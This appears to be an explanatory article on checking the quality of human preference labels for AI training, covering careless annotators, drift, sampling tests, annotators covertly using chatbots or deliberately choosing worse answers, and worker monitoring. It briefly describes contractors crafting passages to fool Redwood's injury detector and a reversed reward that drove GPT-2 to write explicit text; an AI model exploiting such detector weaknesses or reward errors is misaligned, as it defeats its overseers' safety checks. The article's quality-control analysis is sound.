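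Someone on the same project accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while reorganising the code, so GPT-2 learned to write what annotators liked least. Reversing the reward alone would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty that kept the model's text close to ordinary language, so the text stayed fluent. Annotators had been instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, and GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else, even when it was given an innocent opening.

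The researchers were asleep and didn't find out until training had finished. They suggest that an Andon cord could have prevented this. At Toyota's factories, any worker can pull this cord to stop the production line. In a labelling project, it could be a button that lets any annotator pause training.

A report button may not be enough by itself. Annotators already had an instruction to rate explicit text low, so each could have kept doing so without realising anything was wrong. They would also need to know what to report, such as a queue that suddenly fills with one kind of text. If researchers switch to collecting labels in batches, no annotator sees what the model writes between batches, so someone would still have to read a few samples during training.

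### Quick checks

Most problems are less dramatic than this, and a team can look for many of them without knowing the right answer to any item.

| Check | Likely to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | Answers too fast for someone who read the text | Slow guessing |
| Share of first-option choices | Someone who always clicks the same side | Random clicking |
| Share of choices for the longer response | One person who judges by length | A taste for length that everyone shares |
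| Runs of identical answers | Someone repeating one answer | Someone who varies their guesses |
| Change from an annotator's own past | Fatigue or a new shortcut | Errors present from the start |
| Small pilot batch | Common misreadings | Rare cases and later fatigue |
| Channel for questions | Ambiguities that annotators notice | Rules they wrongly think they understand |

A minimum answer time has to suit the task. For *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset about people's taste in images and videos, researchers did the task themselves and set minimums of 10 seconds for a still image and 30 seconds for a video. They discarded all faster answers and flagged anyone who answered too fast more than 20% of the time on any type of material. They excluded 16 of 145 annotators based on this check and two others.

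Honest people can also be very fast. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared pairs of stories of about 500 words each and made six judgements per pair. One student took a median of 108 seconds per pair, while the slowest took 418. Reading both stories in 108 seconds requires more than 550 words a minute, even with no time spent on the judgements. The researchers kept this student's labels because the student was an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace, and because removing the labels changed the overall results by at most 1.9 percentage points.

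The student's background is a reasonable explanation, but the other evidence is weak. Someone clicking at random could also keep a steady pace, and removing them would barely change the results. The seven students together preferred one type of model only 55% of the time, so removing one who chose at random would have moved this figure by about 1 point. Repeating a few pairs would have been a better test.

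Response time also seems to be a better indicator of a person's overall accuracy than of whether a particular answer is right. In the experiment on emissions figures by Beck and colleagues, participants spent an average of 55 seconds on both the items they got right and those they got wrong. People who spent more time overall were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. Participants tended to speed up, from 71 seconds per item on the first three to 48 on the rest, so a minimum time based on the first few items could wrongly flag people who had simply learned the task.

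### Positions, lengths and runs

If the software shuffles the two responses, a careful annotator should choose the one on the left about half the time. Over 100 items, this share will usually fall between 40% and 60%. Someone who clicks on the left without reading for one item in five, and judges the rest properly, will choose the left about 60% of the time. This is hard to distinguish from chance after 100 items but obvious after 400, when a careful annotator's share will usually fall between 45% and 55%. The check can't detect someone who clicks at random, however many items the team examines, because they will also choose the left about half the time.

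Longer responses are often better, so the team has no natural target for how often an annotator should choose them. It has to compare each annotator with others who judge similar pairs. If the others choose the longer response 60% of the time, someone at 75% after 200 pairs may be judging by length. Someone at 50% may be clicking at random, or may just like short answers. If all the annotators have drifted to 75%, comparing them with each other won't reveal the problem, and the team has to compare their choices with those of independent experts.

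Long runs of the same answer are more common than most people expect. If positions are shuffled, about 60% of careful annotators will choose the same side at least ten times in a row during 1,000 two-way choices. A limit of 20 in a row would wrongly flag about one careful annotator in 1,000.

*Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) uses a related rule for pictures of people in computer-fitted clothes. The researchers excluded anyone who gave the same answer on more than 80% of tasks, disagreed with the majority on more than 60%, or failed test questions with obvious answers. These rules removed 58% of about 1.15 million annotations. The 80% rule may suit a task with a balanced mix of answers, but it could fail badly when one answer is almost always correct. Only 2.4% of Redwood's ordinary passages contained an injury, so the rule would have excluded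 every careful annotator.

### Noticing drift

Annotators who start well can get worse or start applying the rules differently. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana as positive, negative or neutral, with two further options for unclear cases. After a training round on 65 tweets, the students labelled seven batches of about 500. Their agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. A manager who watched only the cumulative kappa would have missed most of the decline, because it was still 0.76 at the end, which counts as "excellent" on the scale the researchers used.

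Labelling speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. The typical time between a student's consecutive labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the biggest speedup came early, while agreement was still high. Agreement dropped most between the fourth and fifth batches, after speed had levelled off. Speed also had no visible relationship with agreement on individual tweets.

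Runs of identical labels became longer, especially for two of the students. The average run rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the students had started labelling automatically. The evidence is suggestive, but some of the increase could come from the mix of tweets. If the three main labels are equally common and the tweets are in random order, a careful annotator's runs would average 1.5 labels. With the mix in the finished dataset (15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral), they would average 1.6.

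Agreement was most strongly related to timing. When all three students labelled a tweet within one minute, kappa was 0.98, and when their labels were more than a day apart, it was 0.65. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time are in a similar state of mind and interpret unclear cases similarly. They recommend that annotators finish each batch within a set period. But the students also labelled the early batches closest together in time, so the pattern may partly reflect how tired or busy they were. The last batch took a month and ran into the end of the semester. Students who worked at the same time may also have discussed the tweets, although they couldn't see each other's labels in the software. If so, the high early agreement would overstate their independent accuracy.

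A worker's accuracy can also decline within a day. *Minority Reports* (2025) tracks how often each worker gives a minority answer in each hour, and notes that accuracy changes with how long people have worked without rest. Checking this requires several people to label the same items, which is expensive. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), OpenAI generally gave 5% of its ranking tasks to ten people. If the other 95% have one label each, this raises the number of labels by 45%.

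A cheaper method is to compare an annotator's recent labels with their own earlier ones. Suppose someone marked 20% of their first 400 items as harmful and then marks 35% of the next 100. Chance would rarely produce such a jump. The annotator may have changed their standard, but the queue may also have changed. If colleagues who received the same mix of items show the same jump, the manager should look at the items and the latest instructions before questioning anyone. (A sudden change may also mean that someone has started using a chatbot.)

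Slow changes are harder to see. If the share of harmful ratings rises by one point a week, comparing each week with the one before will show almost nothing, so the team should also compare each week with the first month. In OpenAI's 2019 project, annotators rated texts from 1 to 10, and their ratings drifted as the model changed and they got used to its output, so a 7 early in training might not mean the same as a 7 later. The researchers then had annotators choose the best of four texts instead, which avoids this problem but can't show whether all four are better than earlier texts.

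### Pilot batches and questions

A small pilot before full-scale work can show how annotators read the instructions. Eckman and colleagues recommend testing tasks on a few annotators first and letting them report unclear points early. They contrast this with a common practice in which annotators receive a PDF, start work immediately and have their labels checked only after collection.

A pilot can reveal a misreading only if it includes items that the misreading affects. If a rule applies to one item in ten, a pilot of 50 items will almost certainly include at least one such item. If it applies to one item in 200, the chance is only 22%, and the team would need about 600 randomly chosen items to raise it to 95%. Adding a few rare cases by hand takes much less work.

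Some problems come from annotators doing exactly what the instructions say. For its injury project, Redwood Research asked contractors to write passages that would fool its detector, pushing the detector's estimate of injury as low as possible while keeping an injury in the passage. In its later review of the project, Redwood explains that most of the passages were borderline because of these instructions. One typical example only hints that a character slit someone's throat the day before. After the paper came out, a researcher spent about 40 minutes with the same tools and wrote a passage with an unmistakable death, which the detector gave a 0.10% chance of being injurious.

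Checks on speed or clicking patterns would not have flagged the contractors, because they had followed the instructions. Reading a small first batch might have shown Redwood that it needed to ask for more obvious injuries. Redwood also regretted updating the detector only once while contractors were using the final tools. Many contractors found a simple trick and repeated it. If Redwood had collected many small batches and retrained the detector after each one, the detector might have learned each trick quickly, and the contractors would have had to find new ones.

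A channel for questions can reveal unclear rules between batches. In its 2022 work on critiques, OpenAI used Slack to send annotators instructions, gather feedback and discuss tasks. But annotators may not use such a channel. The software for labeling the Setswana tweets had a comment field that the students never used, even though they disagreed over "negative" and "neutral" far more than over any other pair of labels. People paid per item also lose money when they stop to ask. An answer given to one annotator should be added to everyone's guidelines, or annotators will end up following different rules.

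### A test that stops early

A sequential test can keep the number of checks low when someone compares labels with correct answers from expert review or gold questions. The checker examines one randomly chosen label at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this method in the 1940s.

Suppose a batch is good if 5% of its labels are wrong and bad if 20% are, and the team accepts a 5% risk of being wrong in each direction. Each check changes a score that starts at zero:

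- a wrong label adds ln(0.20 / 0.05) = 1.39
- a right label subtracts ln(0.95 / 0.80) = 0.17

The checker continues until the score reaches ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94, which fails the batch, or −2.94, which passes it. A wrong label moves the score much further than a right one because wrong labels are four times as likely in a bad batch as in a good one, while right labels are common in both.

If the first three labels are all wrong, the score is 4.16 and the batch fails. If the first 18 are all right, the score falls just below −2.94 and the batch passes. The table shows when the checker can stop in other cases.

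| Wrong labels so far | The batch fails if the last of them comes by | The batch passes after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 18 checks |
| 1 | – | 27 checks |
| 2 | – | 36 checks |
| 3 | Check 10 | 45 checks |
| 4 | Check 19 | 54 checks |

On average, a batch with 5% wrong labels takes about 31 checks and one with 20% takes about 23. A fixed-length test with the same risks would take 50. Batches with error rates between 5% and 20% are the hardest to judge. If 11% of labels are wrong, the test takes about 44 checks on average and is almost equally likely to pass or fail the batch. It occasionally takes much longer, so the team should set a maximum number of checks.

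The test takes longer when the right answer is a matter of opinion. In the 2019 project, two researchers chose the same text out of four only about 60% of the time. Suppose a good annotator differs from a researcher on 38% of items and a careless one on 53%, the same 15-point gap as before. The test would need nearly 60 checks on average to identify either one. The 2019 researchers proposed changing the task instead, for example by asking annotators to describe what is wrong with a summary. Two people who disagree about which fault is the worst may still agree that both faults are real.

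### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Sequential tests are one form of acceptance sampling, which the US military used to decide whether to accept deliveries of equipment. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian et al., 2024) applies acceptance sampling to labels. The buyer chooses an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one, and the risk of a wrong decision in each case. These choices determine how many labels to check and how many errors to allow.

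In the paper's strict setting, an error rate of 1% is good enough and 3% is unacceptable. For a batch of 1,000 labels, one plan is to check 428 and reject the batch if more than 8 are wrong. By direct calculation, this plan rejects a batch with 1% errors well under 1% of the time and accepts one with 3% errors about 5% of the time. Double sampling starts with a check of 298 labels. The batch passes if 4 or fewer are wrong and fails if more than 11 are. Otherwise, the buyer checks another 298 and rejects the batch if the two samples together contain more than 11 errors.

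Klie and colleagues report that acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with comparable guarantees. They also simulated 1,000 inspections on each of two datasets, CoNLL 2003 (news text with names marked) and IMDB (film reviews labeled positive or negative), whose errors other researchers had already counted. The table shows the average number of checks under the strict setting.

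| Method | CoNLL 2003 (6.4% errors) | IMDB (2.0% errors) |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 585 | 682 |
| Two samples, stopping early | 361 | 683 |
| One label at a time, with a maximum | 92 | 462 |
| Estimating the error rate | 803 to 1,389 | 992 to 1,993 |

The reduction in checks is very large for CoNLL 2003 because its error rate is far above the limit. IMDB's error rate of 2% is halfway between the acceptable and unacceptable rates, so checking takes much longer and the results were inconclusive. The reduction can also disappear under a more relaxed setting, where estimating IMDB's error rate required as few as 260 checks, while taking one sample required 305 and checking one label at a time without a maximum took 620.

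Acceptance sampling takes fewer checks than estimating label quality, partly because it only determines whether to accept a batch. This is enough for a team deciding whether to pay for the batch, but a team that wants to know whether quality is improving still needs the estimate.

The method also assumes that errors are independent, which labelling errors often aren't. Suppose ten annotators each label 100 items in a batch. Nine mislabel 1% of their items, and the tenth, who has misread a rule, mislabels 20%. The batch has an error rate of about 2.9%, so it may well pass under the relaxed setting, where 2% is good enough and 5% is unacceptable. Checking each person's work separately would find the tenth annotator's errors, though it takes more checks in total. For labels on steps of a math solution, the team should sample whole solutions, because one misunderstanding can affect several steps.

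### What 100 checks can prove

Many teams check a round number of labels and report how many seemed wrong. Daniel Ziegler, commenting online as dmz, described one such check from Redwood's injury project, in which contractors also compared the quality of pieces of text. Redwood's researchers looked at 100 random comparisons from an earlier round and disagreed with the contractors on 5. In 4 of those 5, either the contractors or the researchers had chosen "equally good" or "equally bad", while the other had chosen one text as better.

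With 5 disagreements out of 100, the 95% interval for the true rate is roughly 2% to 11%. This is good evidence that the contractors weren't choosing at random, but the interval is too wide to tell whether the labels were excellent or mediocre. The estimate also depends on what counts as an error. If disagreements about ties don't count, only 1 remains, and the interval is roughly 0.2% to 5%. Ziegler mentioned 10 other comparisons that seemed somewhat borderline. If a stricter checker had rejected those too, the count would have been 15 and the interval about 9% to 23%.

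Klie and colleagues make a similar point about batches of 1,000. When the true error rate is 5%, a sample of 100 estimates it to within about 4 percentage points, and a sample of 200 to within 2.75 points. For a very large dataset, estimating it to within 1 point would take about 1,800 checks.

Small samples are even less reliable for detecting change. If a team finds 5 errors in 100 labels one month and 10 in 100 the next, chance could easily explain the difference. Redwood's check came from an earlier round, so it is also limited evidence about labels collected later.

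### False accusations

A check that wrongly flags 5% of honest annotators will flag about 50 out of 1,000. If a team runs five such checks and their errors are independent, about 226 of the 1,000 will be wrongly flagged at least once.

Suppose the team also has 50 careless annotators, and one check flags 40 of them along with 50 honest people. The manager could then run the sequential test on the labels of each of these 90 people. If the honest people get 5% of labels wrong and the careless ones 20%, this would take about 2,500 expert checks. It would identify about 38 of the 40 careless people and wrongly fail about 2 of the 50 honest ones.

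The follow-up has to measure something other than speed, because a professional reader who fails a time limit this week will probably fail it next week too, and the second failure adds almost no information. Until the follow-up is complete, the manager can keep the annotator's new labels out of training but continue to pay the annotator. This protects the model without punishing someone for reading quickly.

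## Annotators who use AI or stop trying

An annotator who copies a chatbot's choice on every item can pass most of the checks described so far, because a chatbot can answer factual gold questions, answer repeated items consistently and follow the instruction in an attention check. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), a study of AI use in online surveys, cites evidence that language models handle ordinary attention checks at least as well as people do.

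Annotators who click at random make errors that partly cancel out. An AI-written label may be more accurate than a careless one, but annotators who use the same model will repeat its errors. AI-written labels do little harm on a factual question, such as whether Spain won Euro 2024, but more when the company wants to know what people find offensive. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites research in which AI annotators often relied on surface features and did worse on subjective tasks such as recognising hate speech.

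### When the AI tool shares the bias

In an invented example, a company's chatbot writes responses that are too long, so the company buys new preference labels to correct this. The longer response is better in 800 of the 1,000 pairs, and the shorter one is better in 200. Careful annotators are right 85% of the time on both kinds of pair, and their errors are independent. Other annotators copy the labels of an AI tool that is biased toward long responses. The tool is right on 98% of the pairs where the longer response is better and 60% of the pairs where the shorter one is better, and it always gives the same pair the same label.

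| | Careful people | Random clickers | People copying the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the longer response is better | 85% | 50% | 98% |
| Right when the shorter response is better | 85% | 50% | 60% |
| Right overall | 85% | 50% | 90% |
| Agreement between two of them | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Majority of three is right when the shorter response is better | 94% | 50% | 60% |

The people copying the tool look like the best annotators, but they do much worse than careful people on the 200 pairs that could correct the chatbot. If every label were right, the longer response would win 80% of the time. It wins 71% of the time in the careful people's labels and 86% in the tool's, so the tool's labels would strengthen the bias toward longer responses that the company was trying to remove.

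Removing the annotators who agree least with the rest of the team makes the problem worse. A careful annotator agrees with the AI tool on 78% of pairs but with another careful annotator on only 75%. In a team of eight careful annotators and two who copy the tool, a manager who used this method would therefore remove careful annotators first.

### Contractors on OpenAI projects

Contractors use AI for this kind of work, as Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. The technology news site 404 Media published his investigation on 22 September. He obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. Two worked for Mercor, a company that hires experts to review AI responses. According to one document, the projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors.

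Two of the three said that people had lost their work for using AI, and one said this happened "all the time". One contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor told him that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so. This is good evidence that companies remove contractors for using AI, but it doesn't show how many they have removed or what share of OpenAI's labels came from a chatbot.

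A week earlier, 404 Media had described a project in which contractors rate ChatGPT's replies to real users, partly to make sure the replies aren't too flattering. If a contractor left that judgment to a chatbot that favors flattering replies, the same problem would arise as in the length example.

One of the documents covers reviewers, who check other contractors' work and look for signs of AI use. It tells them to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." It forbids them to use AI-detection software such as GPTZero, calling such software unreliable. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even to translate or to tidy their comments. They also may not tell contractors what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

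Mercor also says it invests in tools to detect misuse. This need not contradict the ban, since a company can record how people work without asking reviewers to run their comments through a detector.

The ban on detectors is sensible, but human judgement is a weak replacement. Xu and Malkin cite a study in which people did only slightly better than chance at recognising AI-written text. Judging the overall pattern across many samples from one contractor should help, but honest writers repeat themselves too. Someone who learned formal English at school may write in the same polished way on every item, so a hundred suspicious comments from that person aren't independent evidence of AI use. Withholding the reasons also makes it hard for an honest contractor to answer an accusation.

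### Measured rates

Most measurements of AI use come from tasks where people write text. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to distinguish older human summaries from ChatGPT summaries written for the same task. It was 97% to 99% accurate in tests, while GPTZero recognised only 6 of 10 ChatGPT summaries. The classifier labelled 33% to 46% of the workers' summaries as AI-written, depending on the confidence threshold. Because there were only 46 summaries, the uncertainty range for this share is about 20% to 61%.

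The same researchers and others then repeated the task on Prolific (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). The classifier flagged about a third of 168 summaries as written with a language model. It flagged 55% of those by people who had copied text and 9% of those by people who had not. If that 9% were all false alarms, the same false-alarm rate applied to everyone, and the classifier missed nothing, the true share of summaries written with a language model would be about 27%.

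Xu and Malkin collected more recent data in July and August 2025 from a survey about privacy and drones. They recorded keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs, then inspected the answers by hand. They counted a participant as an AI user if the participant seemed to have used AI for at least one written answer, even if only to improve the grammar.

| Study | People or summaries | Estimated AI use | Error rate of the detection method |
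|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, Mechanical Turk, 2023 | 46 | 33% to 46% | 1% to 3% in tests |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, Prolific, 2023 | 168 | 33% to 35% | Uncertain on real workers |
| Xu and Malkin, Prolific, 2025 | 50 per version of the survey | Under 10% | Unknown |
| Xu and Malkin, Mechanical Turk, 2025 | 49 in the ordinary version | Over 80% | Unknown |

The gap between the two platforms in 2025 is far too large to be chance. The exact figures are much less certain, because nobody knows which answers came from AI. Xu and Malkin tried to estimate an error rate by randomly assigning 88 students to use AI or not, but the students behaved too differently from online workers for this to work. Pasting alone proves little, because workers in the 2023 Mechanical Turk study pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, and some of it came from the abstract they were summarising.

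Asking people whether they used AI is also unreliable. In a second Prolific experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues found 31 people with strong signs of AI use, such as leftover text from ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted it.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, asked researchers instead. Of 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 said they had seen AI-written ones. The share rose to 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed it. (Nine of the 155 people who completed this survey said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.)

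None of these figures measures how often annotators use AI for preference labels. Choosing between two responses takes less effort than writing a summary, so annotators may have less reason to use AI, but a choice also leaves less evidence of AI use than a written summary does. Some projects ask for a written justification, but one written by AI doesn't prove that AI made the choice, because an annotator may choose honestly and have a chatbot write up the reasons.

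### Detecting AI in multiple-choice labels

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for labels that contain no text to examine. The company first has an AI model label the items, then scores annotators by how much their answers have in common beyond what the AI's labels would explain. This is a form of peer prediction, which judges people's answers against each other's when nobody knows the right ones.

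In the length example, the tool prefers the longer response in 864 of the 1,000 pairs. A careful person prefers the shorter response in about 186 of those 864. If two careful people chose independently in these pairs, they would both choose the shorter response in about 40. They actually do so in about 75 pairs, because both can recognise some of the tool's mistakes. People who copy the tool or click at random don't show this extra agreement with careful people. Someone who copies the tool never chooses the shorter response in these pairs, and someone who clicks at random matches a careful person only as often as chance predicts.

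The researchers prove that their method works under certain conditions and report that it detected low-effort cheating in real datasets. The method requires several people to label the same items, and the company's AI labels must resemble those that annotators might copy. A sincere annotator whose taste matches the AI's could get a low score, so the method is better for choosing whose work to review than for deciding whom to dismiss.

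### Choosing the worst answer on purpose

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose a response at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They wanted to sabotage the models' training, but doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating responses too.

For a large project, that doubt is reasonable. Suppose 300 people share the work equally and are each right 90% of the time. If one of them always chooses the response they think is worse, the dataset's accuracy falls only to 89.7%. But if three people cover a specialist subject, one saboteur reduces accuracy there from 90% to 63%.

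A consistent saboteur is easy to spot with gold questions, and the Dawid–Skene method would in effect reverse their labels. Labels from an annotator who mixes random and reversed choices are less informative. If the annotator split their work evenly between the two, they would be right 30% of the time, so reversing their labels would make only 70% of them right.

A manager can't infer a motive from low accuracy. An annotator will also repeatedly choose the worse response if they have misunderstood which end of the scale means "better" or if their software swaps the two buttons. The manager should rule out these explanations before accusing anyone of sabotage.

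### False accusations

Like a failed gold-question test, a flag for AI use is weaker evidence of misconduct when misconduct is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of annotators who use AI and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. On a platform where 8% of annotators use AI, 39% of the detector's flags would be false, compared with about 1% on a platform where 80% do.

Researchers often penalise workers on uncertain evidence. Velutharambath and colleagues found that of 44 researchers who had seen AI-written answers, 17 had rejected submissions, 17 had blocked workers and 7 had withheld payment. Only 9 reported that a worker had voluntarily disclosed using AI, so at least 8 had rejected work without such a disclosure. The most common signs they noticed were an AI-like writing style and very fast completion. Speed may justify excluding an answer, but it doesn't prove that AI wrote it.

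Before dismissing an annotator, a company could ask them to explain a few of their choices in a call, or to label a few new items under supervision. This takes staff time, and nerves may make an honest person do worse, but it tests the annotator's judgement rather than their prose style.

### Monitoring and identity checks

Some companies try to settle such doubts by recording how people work. On 27 October 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, which supplied many of the labels in NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Two are in Austria and one each in France, the Netherlands and Italy, according to The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale*, which quotes noyb's statement. The complaints concern Outlier, a Scale AI platform that noyb says uses more than 900,000 freelancers.

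The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow people while they work, and that the platform records keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. According to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, researchers at DiPLab, a Paris-based collective, found that these records could be turned into a video replay of a whole work session. Workers must also give identity documents and videos of their faces to Persona, a verification company, sometimes repeatedly and, the complaints say, without explanation. Four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and the complaints say none received an answer.

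Scale AI called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate" the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company says it discloses its practices, requires workers' consent, and uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential material and pay people accurately. It also says some projects record time and screen activity with a separate tool that workers agree to and switch on themselves. Regulators have not yet decided whether any of these practices broke the law.

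Volný's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je*, a Czech news report, describes the screen-monitoring terms Outlier published in August 2026. On selected projects, the platform takes a screenshot about once a minute and in some cases records video. According to the terms, these recordings may capture private messages and information about other people. The monitoring applies only during work sessions on those projects, so the terms don't show that Outlier watches all 900,000 people this way.

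Monitoring can show that someone pasted a paragraph into a comment box, but it is poor evidence about the quality of a preference label. An annotator may not touch the keyboard for several minutes because they are reading two long responses carefully or because they have left the room. The reports on Scale AI contain no measurements of whether monitoring improves labels or reduces AI use. noyb says it also found trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook on the platform, and it is hard to see how these would help anyone check a label.

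The case for identity checks is stronger. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for Outlier, Prolific and similar platforms, where pay depends partly on the worker's country. Someone who buys an account also gets credit for entry tests that someone else passed. Scale AI states in its *Privacy Policy* that it may collect selfies, identity documents and facial measurements, both at sign-up and "at regular intervals thereafter", to reduce fraud. Repeated checks make it harder to sell an account after verification, but a verified person can still copy a chatbot's answer. The company also has to protect a large store of sensitive data.

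### Bans, better pay and permitted use

Asking people not to use AI helps somewhat. Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of the summary task. Estimated AI use was 27.6% with no restrictions and 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image. Asking them more vaguely to use their "own words" had little effect.

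These measures have drawbacks. Workers directly asked to avoid AI included fewer essential keywords, even among summaries that the classifier judged to be human. AI-written summaries kept more keywords than human ones (40% compared with 31%) but were much more similar to each other. Xu and Malkin found that blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered answer quality. On Prolific, they found no AI use among the 50 people they had asked to avoid it, but use there was already so low that this may be chance.

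Contracts like Mercor's make the rule clear and give the company grounds to remove people. They also give people a strong reason not to admit using AI, which makes the company's estimates of AI use less reliable.

Better pay might reduce the temptation to rush. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* notes accusations of underpayment and wage theft against companies that manage this kind of work. Outlier also offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to a DiPLab researcher quoted in The Straits Times. Meeting that target would take one task every seven minutes without sleep, so the bonus gives annotators a strong incentive to take shortcuts.

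But pay alone is unlikely to solve the problem. The 2023 Mechanical Turk task paid about $15 an hour, and at least a third of the summaries still appeared to be AI-written. Xu and Malkin paid the same $1.25 for a five-minute survey on both platforms, so a difference in pay can't explain why AI use was so much higher on one. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions pay above $50 an hour on some OpenAI assignments, but nobody has published how removal rates varied with pay. None of these studies randomly varied pay to measure its effect on AI use.

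Companies can also allow AI help and record it. Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating all AI use as cheating, since some tasks may benefit from it. Skywork's annotators could consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. Velutharambath and colleagues found that 27% of researchers who had seen AI-written answers kept some of them in their data, labeled as possibly AI-generated, which lets others leave them out later.

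A company would learn more by recording the annotator's choice before showing the AI's, and then recording any change. In the length example, a careful person and the tool would disagree on about 217 pairs. The tool would choose the longer response in about 186 of these and the shorter one in about 32 (the counts are rounded). If the tool were right 90% of the time whichever response was longer, it would choose the longer response in about 125 of the disagreements and the shorter one in about 95. A company that kept both answers could therefore notice the tool's bias toward longer responses before training on its labels.

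Recording an annotator's answer both before and after they see the AI's answer takes longer, and people may still defer to the AI, as participants often did in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. For a factual question such as a medication dosage, the company can have an expert check the items where the annotator changed their answer. If the company wants the annotator's own opinion, it should use the first answer.

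## Label quality against speed and volume

Every safeguard in the earlier sections uses money or time that could have gone toward more labels. A team with a fixed budget can label more items, collect more labels on each item, or pay someone more trusted to check finished labels. Suppose the budget covers 30,000 labels from annotators who are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. Suppose also that a check costs as much as three labels and the checker is always right.

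| Plan | Items | Wrong labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per item | 30,000 | 6,000 | 80% |
| Three labels per item, majority wins | 10,000 | 1,040 | 89.6% |
| One label per item, with a random third of the items checked | 15,000 | 2,000 | 86.7% |

With three labels, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The third label affects the result only when the first two differ, which happens on 32% of items. Buying it only in those cases gives the same accuracy with an average of 2.32 labels per item, so the budget would cover about 12,900 items instead of 10,000. Checks would also be more effective if a model helped to choose which labels to check.

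Voting gains little when one annotator is much better than the others. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) works out when a majority of three is more accurate than its best member. If the three are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90.2% of the time. A team that knew who the best annotator was could use only that person and get almost the same accuracy for a third of the price. Voting won't correct a bias that the annotators share, so that requires separate checks.

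### Another label or another item

The majority votes are cleaner, but the single labels include more than two and a half times as many right answers. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) gives a rough way to weigh quality against volume. If a random share ε of preference labels is wrong, and the training method allows for this, a team needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as it would with error-free labels to get the same guarantee of quality. With 20% errors, each label is therefore worth about 0.36 of an error-free one.

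The next table applies this rate to the first two plans. Its last column covers cases where the team must also pay for the items.

| Each annotator is right | 30,000 single labels are worth | 10,000 majority votes are worth | Votes win if preparing an item costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 1,200 perfect labels | 880 | 0.7 labels |
| 70% | 4,800 | 3,200 | 1.0 labels |
| 80% | 10,800 | 6,300 | 1.7 labels |
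| 90% | 19,200 | 8,900 | 4.1 labels |

If new items are free, labeling each item once is the best choice in every row. Items for preference labels can be very cheap, because a model writes both responses. Items cost much more when a person has to write them, as Redwood's contractors did when they rewrote passages to fool its detector.

Sheng and colleagues used 12 correctly labelled datasets to test whether it is better to relabel existing items or label new ones. They simulated annotator errors by reversing labels at random, trained decision trees (simple models that classify an item through a series of questions) on the results, and tested the trees against correct labels. On a dataset about mushrooms, when unlabelled items were free, relabelling the same 100 items gave better results than labelling new ones if annotators were right 60% of the time. Labelling new items gave better results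 when annotators were right 80% of the time and the relabelled set had only 50 items. The researchers then set the cost of each new item to that of three labels. With annotators who were right 60% of the time, collecting five labels per item beat collecting one on 11 of the datasets and tied on the other.

The mushroom result at 60% conflicts with the table, where single labels are better whenever items are free. This is probably because the decision trees treated every label as correct and so learned some of the errors, while the exchange rate assumes a training method that allows for label errors.

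Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, estimate how reliable each annotator is when each example has only one label. They train a model on these labels and compare each annotator's labels with the model's predictions. An annotator who often disagrees with the model probably makes many errors, so the next round of training gives that person's labels less weight. Two rounds were enough in their experiments.

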